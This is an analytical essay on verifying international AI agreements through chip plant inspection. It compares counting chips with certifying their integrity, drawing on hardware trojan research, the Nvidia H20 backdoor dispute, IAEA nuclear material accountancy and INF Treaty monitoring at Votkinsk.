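# Counting what leaves a plant versus certifying that every chip is untampered

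## Counting chips and certifying them: the two questions

Governments that agree to limit AI development would want to check that the other side keeps the agreement. Large AI models run on specialised chips, and only a few plants make the most advanced ones, so many proposals for an AI treaty start with the chips. Some would have inspectors track how many chips exist and where they are. Others would have states show compliance using what can be called a treaty chip, which might, for example, record or limit what AI hardware does.

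Arms control offers precedents for posting inspectors at plants. American and Soviet inspectors lived beside each other's missile plants and monitored what left, and international inspectors check the nuclear material in a plant against its records. A chip plant could also host a resident inspector, stationed there continuously by another state or an international body. Suppose this inspector counts 500 treaty chips leaving through the gate. Even if the count is perfect, nobody can tell from it whether any of the 500 contains a circuit that the treaty partners never agreed to.

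*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of finding out where a country keeps its AI chips, which show why the difference between counting chips and certifying them matters. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and put up cameras. This method fails if someone smuggles chips. In the high-tech version, each chip proves its rough location by answering servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is near the server. This method depends on the manufacturer having built the right mechanism into every chip and protected it against tampering. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A hidden circuit that leaked the key would also make this possible, even though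 the inspectors' count would still be correct.

### Number, type and integrity

An inspector who signs a certificate for a shipment of chips might be vouching for its number, its type or its integrity.

The inspector certifies the number of chips by watching the exits, counting the chips that leave and comparing the total with the plant's production records. The certificate is false if some chips left by another route, or if the plant made a batch and kept it out of the records.

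Certifying type means confirming that each item is the declared kind. The inspector reads the markings, measures the package and perhaps runs an electrical test to check that the chip performs as its model should. A plant could make this certificate false by putting a different product, such as a more powerful chip without the treaty functions, in the declared package.

A chip has integrity if its circuits match an agreed design and that design has no hidden function. To certify this, an inspector has to examine the circuits, which nobody can see from outside, and someone has to have understood the design. One altered circuit in one chip makes a certificate for the whole shipment false.

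Errors in counting and in certification also differ in how much they matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with uses of AI hardware that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, and at that scale a miscount of two or three chips matters very little. Missing one tampered chip can matter more. *Part III* of a series on treaty hardware commissioned by the British research agency ARIA (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes possible cheaters by their goals. A state that wanted to evade rules on developing AI would have to compromise a large number of chips, while one that wanted to carry a powerful model out of the supervised system might need only a single compromised device.

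Counting is still necessary, though. Aarne and Petrie also list ways to cheat without tampering with any treaty chip. A state could secretly manufacture powerful chips without the treaty mechanism, or stockpile legal ones and assemble them into a hidden cluster. Certificates of integrity don't help against either method, so inspectors need good figures on production and stocks.

### From drawing to chip

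A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a very large number of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, beneath layers of metal wiring. Engineers write code that describes what the chip should do, and software assembles the circuit from a library of ready-made blocks called standard cells, each performing an elementary operation such as turning a 1 into a 0. The result is a layout, a file that specifies the shape and position of everything on the chip, layer by layer. If states agree on a layout and compare manufactured chips with it, it serves as their reference layout.

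The company that designs a chip usually does not make it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that advanced factories cost so much that most design houses own none and send their layout files to a separate manufacturer, called a foundry. The layout file determines the patterns on a set of plates, called masks, and the foundry uses each mask to print one layer of the chip many times over on a wafer, a disc of silicon. The finished wafer holds many copies of the chip side by side, each called a die. Machines cut the dies apart, a packaging plant seals each one in a casing with electrical contacts, and testers check that the finished chip works. By then, several firms, often in several countries, have handled the design or the silicon.

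At any of these hand-overs, someone could insert a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuits that alters what the chip does. A trojan can change the result of a calculation, make the chip wear out early or open a secret channel for data. Dorschel and colleagues designed one for Ibex, a small processor core, by swapping standard cells for others that look the same. Their trojan gives a program privileges it should not have. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because a trojan can stay dormant until a particular condition triggers it, and a tester who does not know the condition sees a chip that works. The owner cannot repair the chip with a software update.

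Such an attack does not require the whole plant to conspire. An outsider could intercept the layout file on its way to the foundry or break into the foundry's file store. One employee with access to the files could swap a few cells, and unsuspecting colleagues would then carry the change through normal production.

Where a change is made largely determines how many chips it affects. An alteration to the layout or a mask appears in every chip the foundry prints from it, which is uniform tampering. Selective tampering affects only some chips in a run. For example, someone might print a few wafers from a second, altered set of masks, or swap finished chips on the way to the customer.

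### Why a rival state would doubt a treaty chip

Aarne and Petrie's treaty chip is a "guarantee processor", which sits on the same device as an AI chip and produces claims about that chip's past and future behaviour that other states can verify. It could also enforce rules, such as letting the AI chip run only under a valid licence. Baker and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which the AI chips themselves log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the six verification methods they compare, but they call the security challenges severe, giving untrusted suppliers as an example.

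When one state inspects another's data centres, either may distrust chips that the other supplied. The inspected state has reason to fear that the chips leak its models or that a foreign government can switch them off. The inspecting state has to wonder whether the logs are true.

One example is a dispute over the H20, an ordinary commercial chip. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designed it to stay within US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale there anyway in April 2025, then lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report, the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and supporting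 documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it.

The regulator asserted that people had found serious security problems in Nvidia's chips. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American experts' view that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. These grounds concern what Nvidia could put into a chip and do not identify any circuit in the H20.

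Nvidia denied the charge immediately, then responded at more length in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a deliberate backdoor for the government, in which researchers soon found fundamental flaws. This is a decent argument that backdoors are bad engineering, but it is weak evidence about the H20, because a company that had installed a backdoor on its government's orders would publish the same post. Beijing does not seem to have been reassured. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had issued notices discouraging firms from using the H20, especially for government and security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump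 Pivot* (2025).

The part of the allegation about Nvidia's abilities has since come to look more plausible. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. In March 2026 an industry association to which Nvidia belongs called the bill's demands "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said privately, but never in writing, that they could meet those demands; the interview is summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool already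 covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor, because customers know they are using Fleet Intelligence, and a chip can report its location without containing a secret circuit.

Washington and Beijing are asking different questions about the same chips. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia wants the American government to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what numbers. Congress is doing something similar. Its leaders have agreed to bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, while the older H200 can still be sold there case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Both concern the type and number of chips. The Chinese regulator wanted to know what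 was inside the chips, which even accurate export statistics would not show.

### What a certificate of integrity has to establish

For a rival state to rely on a treaty chip in its own or another state's data centre, three things must all be true:

1. The agreed design is honest, with no hidden function in it.
2. The chip that inspectors examined matches the agreed design.
3. The chips in use match the chip that inspectors examined.

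Any of them can fail while the other two hold. In the H20 dispute, the Chinese regulator's complaint was about the honesty of Nvidia's design. If the regulator had opened a thousand H20s and found that every one matched Nvidia's layout, it would have learned only that the foundry had followed the design.

Aarne and Petrie mention two precedents for this worry, the American encryption standards DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. Anyone could read those standards, so publishing a design is not enough to rule out sabotage. They are also wary of adapting existing commercial security chips. Manufacturers develop these in a hurry, against weaker attackers than a hostile state, and often entangle them with their other proprietary systems. Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design, or one that rival states draw up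 together from the beginning and in which the designers justify each choice to the others. A choice that nobody could justify would then stand out. This would make sabotage harder, but it is difficult to judge how much harder, because a competent saboteur will have an innocent reason ready. They think a new joint design may be needed most for the enclosure that protects the processor from tampering, because the science there is less settled. The processor's logic is easier to check after the fact, so they think states could probably adapt an existing design for that part.

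Even if states trust a design's code, a dishonest employee, corrupted design software or a circuit block bought from a third party could add something when the code is turned into a layout. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is clean, which is reasonable for a company checking its foundry but much less so for a state checking its rival. Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem how to decide whether a scanned hardware layout matches the code that is supposed to describe it.

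Even if nobody has tampered with the design, someone at the foundry can swap a cell, which alters the chip but not the reference layout. To find the swap, inspectors would use destructive inspection, which leaves the chip unusable. They remove its layers one by one, photograph them under an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout.

The chip that inspectors open and examine never reaches a data centre, so the certificate has to cover chips they have not opened. The foundry could have tampered with some of those and left the examined chip clean. Or every chip may have left the foundry clean, and someone may have swapped a few later, in a warehouse or a lorry. To protect against such swaps, inspectors need custody, meaning an unbroken record, kept by guards, seals, cameras or identity checks, showing that nobody has altered or swapped a chip between the foundry and the rack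 where it runs.

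## The view that plant inspection verifies quantities and cannot certify chips

The most pessimistic view of resident inspectors in chip plants holds that they could count chips but not certify them. Inspectors at a nuclear or missile plant establish quantities, such as how much plutonium the plant holds or how many missiles left through the gate. Whether a chip has been tampered with is not a quantity, so on this view more inspection of the same kind would make the count more reliable but still not let anyone vouch for what is inside the chips.

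No single author makes this whole argument, and its parts come from people writing about different problems. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the central contrast. It says that inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure the enrichment of its uranium, which separates civilian fuel from weapons material, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that separates a permitted computation from a prohibited one. That claim is about computations, and applying it to circuits is a further step. Scher and Thiergart note that basic serial numbers do not withstand an adversary, so the chip in the rack may not be the chip that someone counted. Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device can be enough for some kinds of cheating. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman of the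 Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that nuclear inspectors have serious trouble even with quantities.

Nuclear material accountancy is the best example for the argument. It is a better example than the American monitoring of the gate at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk because the nuclear inspectors have published their rules and the size of their errors, so anyone can work out what they would miss.

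### How a nuclear plant's accounts work

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. As the IAEA (1985) explains in *IAEA Safeguards Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, accountancy relies on the conservation of matter. If inspectors know what was in a room, what came in and what went out, they know what should still be there.

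The IAEA treats a plant as one or more material balance areas and draws their boundaries where everything that crosses can be measured. One medium-sized uranium fuel plant in the 1985 booklet has three: the store for incoming material, the area where workers process loose powder and pellets, and the area where they assemble and store finished fuel. Key measurement points are places within and between these areas where the material is in a form that can be weighed or analysed.

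The accounts run in cycles. At the start, the operator takes stock. In a uranium fuel plant this usually means stopping production for a few days, cleaning out the process lines, measuring the scrap and tagging every container. IAEA inspectors check a random sample of the result. The operator then keeps a running book, adding what arrives and subtracting what leaves, and the inspectors audit it. At the end of the period everyone takes stock again, and the difference between the book and the real stock is the material unaccounted for:

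material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and finds 114 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 120 kg, so 6 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether 6 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. At plants that handle only sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the figure should be zero, and anything else means someone has made a mistake or taken something. Plants that handle loose powder, pellets or liquid almost never get zero, because scales and chemical analyses have errors, dust sticks to equipment, and some material ends up in waste that is hard to measure. *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore describes two jobs for accountancy.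 Inspectors compare the balance with its measurement uncertainty, and they check the state's declarations with their own measurements.

### What the accounts can detect

The IAEA also needs to decide how large a loss it is looking for. Its unit is the significant quantity, which is roughly the smallest amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose during processing.

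A plant that makes plutonium fuel might handle 1,000 kg of plutonium in each balance period. The glossary lists an expected error of 0.5% for closing the balance at such a plant, so the standard deviation, a measure of scatter, is 5 kg. The IAEA set that percentage in the 1970s from operating experience and regards it as achievable in normal operation. The expected error is 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel and 25% for a separate waste store.

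If nobody has taken any plutonium, the material unaccounted for will still scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 kg. If inspectors set the alarm level at 8.2 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations, chance alone will set off the alarm in 5% of periods. If someone does remove plutonium, the results scatter around the amount removed. For the result to exceed 8.2 kg in 95% of cases, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The total is 3.29 standard deviations, or about 16.5 kg, which is more than two significant quantities.

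A smaller theft is much more likely to escape detection. Someone who takes exactly 8 kg from this plant has a slightly better than even chance of not triggering the alarm. If inspectors lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the example value in the glossary, the alarm level rises to 11.6 kg and the chance of detecting the missing 8 kg falls to about 23%. The 6 kg in the earlier balance would not trigger an alarm at either rate.

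Inspectors can detect smaller losses when the balance is closed more often, because less plutonium passes through the plant in between. With 250 kg per period, the loss they would detect with 95% probability falls to about 4 kg, if the measurement error shrinks in proportion. But a thief can take a little in each period, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats its error in every balance, so adding up many periods does not cancel the error.

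### The dispute over the detection goals

The same percentage error hides more material at a larger plant. Lyman revisits a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT made in 1990 for the Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. Miller found that with a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, inspectors could detect a loss with 95% probability only if it reached 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, they would have about a 6% chance of detecting a theft of 8 kg from the accounts, only slightly higher than the chance of a false alarm when nothing was missing.

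Lyman's examples from working plants are harder to dismiss than the calculation. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which started up in 1988, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 about 69 kg of material was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the stuck powder without opening the gloveboxes, but with an error of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the shortfall public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg.

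The glossary's 0.5% therefore describes a plant whose material is in a measurable form, and Tokai's material was not. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report another case in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, at a closed fuel plant in Cadarache, France. The operator expected about 8 kg of plutonium to remain in the plant's gloveboxes. Two weeks into the clean-up, workers had collected 22 kg, and the authorities thought the total might reach 39 kg.

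At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants were the first to notice the problem, but only eight months after the leak began. European inspectors responsible for Thorp were supposed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, but the delay would have given a thief plenty of time.

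Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that the significant quantities used as units for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. The group estimates that a technically capable state could make a small bomb from 1 kg of plutonium. If so, the detectable loss in the example plant is enough for 16 such bombs.

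Lyman concludes that diversion calls for near-zero tolerance, and that inspectors should accept more false alarms to achieve it, as people do at airports. Lyman's later paper with Kuperman and Sokolow is more cautious, warning that frequent false alarms interrupt production and may lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

The IAEA answered this kind of criticism in its 1985 booklet, twenty years before Lyman's paper. It described the detection goals as guidelines for planning inspections and denied that missing one is a failure of safeguards. An inspection that aims to detect a larger loss still has some chance of detecting a smaller one. The agency added that most of the loose-material plants it then inspected were small enough for a goal of one significant quantity or less. Cochran agrees at least that the experts who proposed the numbers in 1977 called them provisional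 guidelines, and that the IAEA accepted them as such.

Shirley Johnson, who used to run the IAEA's Rokkasho project, gave a more specific reply in a 2009 report, which Kuperman and colleagues quote. Johnson conceded that a 1% error at Rokkasho amounts to 80 kg of plutonium, and wrote that the agency therefore requires additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random, short-notice visits. Kuperman and colleagues objected in 2014 that nobody had yet put these measures into practice.

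Lyman and the other critics seem right about the limits of the accounts alone in a very large plant. A 6% chance of detection, with a 5% false-alarm rate, deters nobody. The IAEA's defence is stronger for smaller plants, where a thief would face roughly even odds of detection, as in the example. It is also fair to judge safeguards by everything inspectors do, including their use of cameras, seals and surprise visits. It is difficult to say how much these measures add at Rokkasho, because nobody in this exchange gives a figure.

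The team that designed the Rokkasho safeguards named full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator as the most important reason for its success. Lyman replies that inspectors most need safeguards to work when the state is not cooperating. Even in friendly Japan, the IAEA agreed to share a laboratory with the plant's operator, partly to save money, which gives the operator an opportunity to tamper with samples. Rival states inspecting each other's chips under an AI treaty would start with much less goodwill.

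The agency and its critics disagree, but both can state their arguments in kilograms and probabilities. They know what counts as a loss and can calculate how large one has to be before the accounts will probably reveal it. Those who think inspection cannot certify chips would say that inspectors can make no comparable calculation for a hidden circuit.

### Four differences between nuclear material and chips

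Counting chips should be easier than accounting for plutonium because chips are discrete items, so an inspector can expect the count to match the records exactly. The main weak point would probably be scrap, since a chip plant could declare working dies defective and take them away, much as a nuclear operator can overstate the plutonium discarded in waste. Two plants could also lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. IAEA inspectors prevent this by visiting both plants at the same time, which would work for data centres too.

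A person who holds the pessimistic view can accept all of this, because the argument concerns what happens after the counting. It rests on four differences:

1. Inspectors can measure mass and isotopes from outside a container, but they cannot measure logic from outside a chip. Plutonium emits neutrons at a rate that depends on how much of it is present, and gamma rays whose energies identify its isotopes. A trojan need not change a chip's weight or appearance.
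2. Nuclear material is interchangeable, while each chip may differ from the next. Inspectors who blend a drum of powder and analyse a spoonful learn about the whole drum. Nobody can blend a crate of chips.
3. Accountancy tolerates a small loss, while one bad chip in the right place may matter. A few missing grams of plutonium do not make a bomb, but a single altered chip might leak a key or a model.
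4. Someone can alter or swap a chip after inspectors have counted it. The count stays correct, and so does the serial number if the cheat copies it.

The difference in what inspectors can measure matters most in practice, and it appears even in proposals that support on-chip technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, allows mechanisms on AI chips, including ones that would let the treaty body disable the chips remotely. But if the treaty body cannot get enough assurance about how someone is using the hardware, the owner must switch it off, and ongoing checks by inspectors or other approved means verify that it stays off. The treaty body then needs to know whether the chips are off, which a person in the room can help establish, rather than what they are computing.

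### The objection from assay, seals and cameras

An IAEA inspector might well object to this picture of the job, because inspectors do more than count containers and trust the labels. They also assay the material, measuring how much of which substance is inside, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has touched it since.

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of falsified item that these measurements should reveal. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing, as when a full container is replaced with an empty one. In a partial defect, some of the material remains, as when a few rods are pulled out of a fuel assembly. In a bias defect, only a small amount has been removed, perhaps repeatedly. Handheld radiation detectors are enough to find the largest defects. For smaller ones, inspectors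 can scan along a fuel rod to check that no pellets are missing, and the IAEA glossary describes a device that can detect the removal of a single pin from an assembly of used fuel. For the smallest, they send samples to a laboratory near Vienna, which dissolves and analyses them.

Accountancy therefore does more than count. A radiation measurement shows that the container holds plutonium of the declared composition, not something else of the same weight. In the terms used for chips, it certifies type as well as number. This point weakens some of the four differences more than others.

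The weakest of these worries is that someone could alter a chip after the count. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with every container they measure. They use seals and cameras to detect any change to an item since they last checked it, a practice they call continuity of knowledge. Inspectors could seal a crate of chips too. Chips may also allow further safeguards. Scher and Thiergart rate giving each chip a secret key or a hard-to-copy physical fingerprint as highly feasible within one to three years, and enclosures that destroy the chip if someone breaks in as moderately feasible within one to five.

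Some of the worry remains because seals and cameras fail, as when a camera loses its light or a forklift tears a seal. IAEA inspectors respond by measuring the material again rather than treating the failure as proof of theft. If the plutonium is all there, the broken seal no longer matters much. Chips have no equivalent check, since ordinary tests miss a dormant trojan and destructive inspection ruins the chip. Inspectors could reject every chip whose seal had failed, but this would be expensive for a whole data centre. It would also give a hostile state an easy way to cause trouble, by breaking seals and calling it an accident.

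Interchangeability only partly distinguishes nuclear material from chips. A dummy fuel assembly is not interchangeable with a real one, and inspectors have always had to allow for dummies. In one respect, chips are more alike than drums of powder, because opening a single chip can reveal tampering that affects all of them. The difference holds when only some chips are tampered with. Nuclear inspectors use random sampling to detect dummies and half-empty drums, and they calculate the sample size starting from the number of items a thief would have to falsify to collect a significant quantity, which is at least eight if each container holds 1 kg of plutonium. Sampling works less well when there are fewer bad items to find, so the strength of this difference depends on how many bad chips a cheat needs.

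Whether the tolerance of small losses separates the two cases also depends on how many chips the cheat needs. Secret training takes thousands, so inspectors could define something like a significant quantity of chips and look for that many, as they do with plutonium. For smuggling a model, that quantity might be one. Lyman would add that society should not tolerate small losses of plutonium either. But a bomb takes at least 1 kg even on Cochran's lowest estimate, so a thief taking 50 grams at a time would have to succeed 20 times, while a chip that leaks the right secret has to succeed only once. The difference therefore holds despite the objection, but only for cheating that one or a few devices can accomplish.

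Inspectors cannot always measure nuclear material from the outside. At Tokai, the measurement error for heavily contaminated plutonium scrap ranged from 10% to 50%. A new kind of reactor fuel, made of tiny uranium kernels inside several protective layers, poses a similar problem. Argonne National Laboratory's *Safeguards Considerations for Coated Particle Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (2022) finds that inspectors need better instruments to verify how much fissile material lies beneath the coating.

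When nuclear inspectors can't measure something from outside, they open it up, roughly as chip inspectors would have to do. At Tokai, they wanted to cut into the gloveboxes. For the scrap, they got the operator to agree to blend it gradually until it was uniform, so that a dissolved sample would represent the rest. They lose very little by destroying the sample, because the plutonium left in the drum is the same as the plutonium they dissolved. Opening one chip would not give inspectors the same assurance about the other chips in its crate.

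Checking a chip for trojans is still different from assaying plutonium, because cheats cannot change plutonium's known signature but will design a trojan around whatever test they expect. Comparing the chip with a reference layout narrows the task, but it requires images that a detector held against the casing cannot supply.

The objection's best evidence against the idea that plant inspection deals only in quantities is that the IAEA checks the plant as well as the material. States have to submit design information when they decide to build, and inspectors visit during construction and afterwards. According to the IAEA's 2017 guide, they may walk through the building with detailed plans to confirm that it matches them and to look for features missing from the drawings that could allow secret production. This is in effect an integrity check, and inspectors repeat it for as long as the plant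 exists.

Inspectors at nuclear plants have certified designs as well as amounts. The nuclear example therefore supports only a narrower claim, that weighing, counting and measuring radiation will not find a trojan. Design checks work on a nuclear plant because pipes and tanks are large enough to see, and because inspectors can examine the same building that the operator will use. The same check on a chip would need a laboratory that can tell an altered circuit from an unaltered one, and the history of nuclear accounting does not show whether such a laboratory is possible.

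## The view that resident inspectors can certify a chip production run

Missiles left the Votkinsk plant by rail, so the American inspectors there could count them easily. It was harder to tell which of two similar missiles was inside a closed canister, so the inspectors measured canisters, X-rayed them and sometimes had one opened. People who think resident inspectors could certify a run of treaty chips can cite this record, because inspectors at a chip plant would do comparable work. They would study the design, watch production and take some of the finished chips apart.

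### Two missiles that looked alike

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official American history, the United States and the Soviet Union had to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, about 2,700 in total. They also promised to build no more. To check this, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates round the clock and patrol the fence, but they had no right to enter the plant.

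The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 km from Moscow. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history republished online by the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had physically similar first stages (the lowest sections, each with its own motor). Their canisters were also much the same size and weight, and travelled in similar railcars. An SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister would have looked like a legal shipment.

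The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles differed on the inside. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in the length of a stage they could not see, without damaging the missile.

Each railcar check began when the Soviet side declared that a missile was about to leave. Cameras and infrared sensors at the gate made it hard to send out anything large undeclared. Inspectors then climbed into the railcar and measured the canister by hand. Measuring let them rule out cargo too small to matter, but it could not show which missile was inside, because an SS-25 canister was always big enough to hold an SS-20.

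The Americans used CargoScan, an X-ray machine in its own building beside the track, to measure the missile's second stage. A cable pulled the railcar through the machine, and the image showed the stage's length and diameter. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed in Geneva that inspectors use sensors and imaging devices of this kind.

As a last resort, the Americans could choose a missile and have the cap of its canister removed to look inside, up to eight times in each treaty year. Eight openings would not catch every banned missile, but a Soviet official planning to smuggle one out had to consider both the X-ray and the chance that inspectors would choose that canister. The openings also turned out to matter because they gave the Americans a check that did not depend on the X-ray machine.

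### Magna, where a measuring rod was enough

The Soviet inspectors at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, had a simpler task, because the United States was not assembling any permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States opened it to inspectors mainly so that both sides would have the same rights.

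Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. The American side had to declare any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage and send it out by a special road. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet inspectors then used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Anything smaller could not be the banned stage. The two governments cut the length threshold to 3.25 metres in December 1989.

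A measuring rod is enough for inspectors when nobody could mistake a permitted item for a banned one. At Votkinsk, a permitted missile could be mistaken for a banned one, so the negotiators agreed on stronger instruments. They also made monitoring depend on this resemblance. If the Soviet Union assembled no lookalike missiles for 12 consecutive months after the second treaty year, both sides would lose the right to monitor the other's plant. This is the best historical argument for the optimists, because a tampered treaty chip also looks like an untampered one, and Votkinsk suggests that rivals can agree to look inside the packaging when they have to.

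In the terms used for chips, though, the Votkinsk inspectors certified number and type but never integrity. They had to establish that a missile was an SS-25, but they didn't need to know whether its guidance computer worked as its designers said. They also had a published dimension to check, the length of the second stage. To fool the X-ray, a Soviet engineer would have had to build an SS-20 with a longer second stage, which would have been a new missile. Inspectors looking for a hidden circuit in a chip would have no such dimension to check.

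Chip inspection also differs from the canister openings because inspectors cannot return a chip that they have taken apart. After the Americans looked inside a canister, the Soviets put the cap back on and sent the missile to its unit.

### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

The treaty gave the Americans the right to X-ray railcars, but in June 1989, a year after it took effect, they still had no working X-ray machine. Soviet officials had yet to approve the machine's technical documents and operating procedures, and Soviet engineers had not finished the building for it. By then, American officials had begun to question their own ambitions. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported as an early lesson of the treaty that the United States had sometimes resorted to technological "overkill" and that complicated instruments had caused delays.

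On 21 December 1989 the two governments signed a Memorandum of Agreement that covered nearly every detail of the inspections, including how to install CargoScan and what it had to do. The X-ray source was installed the following month. American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

The Soviet side did not agree that it was ready. In late February, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials raised concerns about storage of the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets worried about what X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details an image might reveal. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point and cited the treaty and the new memorandum,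 but without success.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured the canister and asked for a scan, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where it stood under constant watch for eight days while their governments argued. Lifflander remembers that the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and tossed a foam football around with the Americans. The plant's managers were less relaxed, because the Defence Ministry was fining them for late deliveries. They told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half in jest, for help paying them.

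On the evening of 9 March the plant announced that the railcar would leave. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked them to open the canister. The Soviets opened it, and the inspectors shone torches along the missile, counted three stages and concluded that it appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar left without a scan, as did two more the same day after manual inspection.

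James Baker, the US secretary of state, sent an official protest to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments also spent five days at Votkinsk working on the machine and its procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still allowed CargoScan to do what the memorandum required. By the end of March, 22 months after the treaty entered into force, the Americans were scanning railcars.

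The argument about the tapes is the most instructive part of this story for chip inspection. The two sides disagreed about the recordings even though they had signed a memorandum only ten weeks earlier. An X-ray of a missile shows an outline and some structure, while a full set of microscope images of a chip's layers is close to a copy of the design. Negotiators could therefore spend much of their time on who keeps the images and for how long. States would be wise to settle this on a trial chip, before a shipment is waiting.

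The treaty's fallback also helped. Peterson could ask for a canister to be opened when the X-ray was in dispute, and a railcar could wait in a building under joint watch. A chip plant would need a sealed store for disputed wafers and someone to pay for the delay, which would cost much more than $27,000. The good outcome should be read with caution, because both governments wanted the treaty to work, and according to Lifflander the Americans chose to call the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. A government looking for a way out of an AI treaty could prolong a dispute about microscope settings for years.

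Verification instruments that exist before talks begin may help bring about an agreement. *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses the INF Treaty to argue that verification technologies can serve statecraft as well as monitoring. Scher and Thiergart cite it in suggesting that good verification could be a catalyst for an AI agreement.

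### What followed under START and New START

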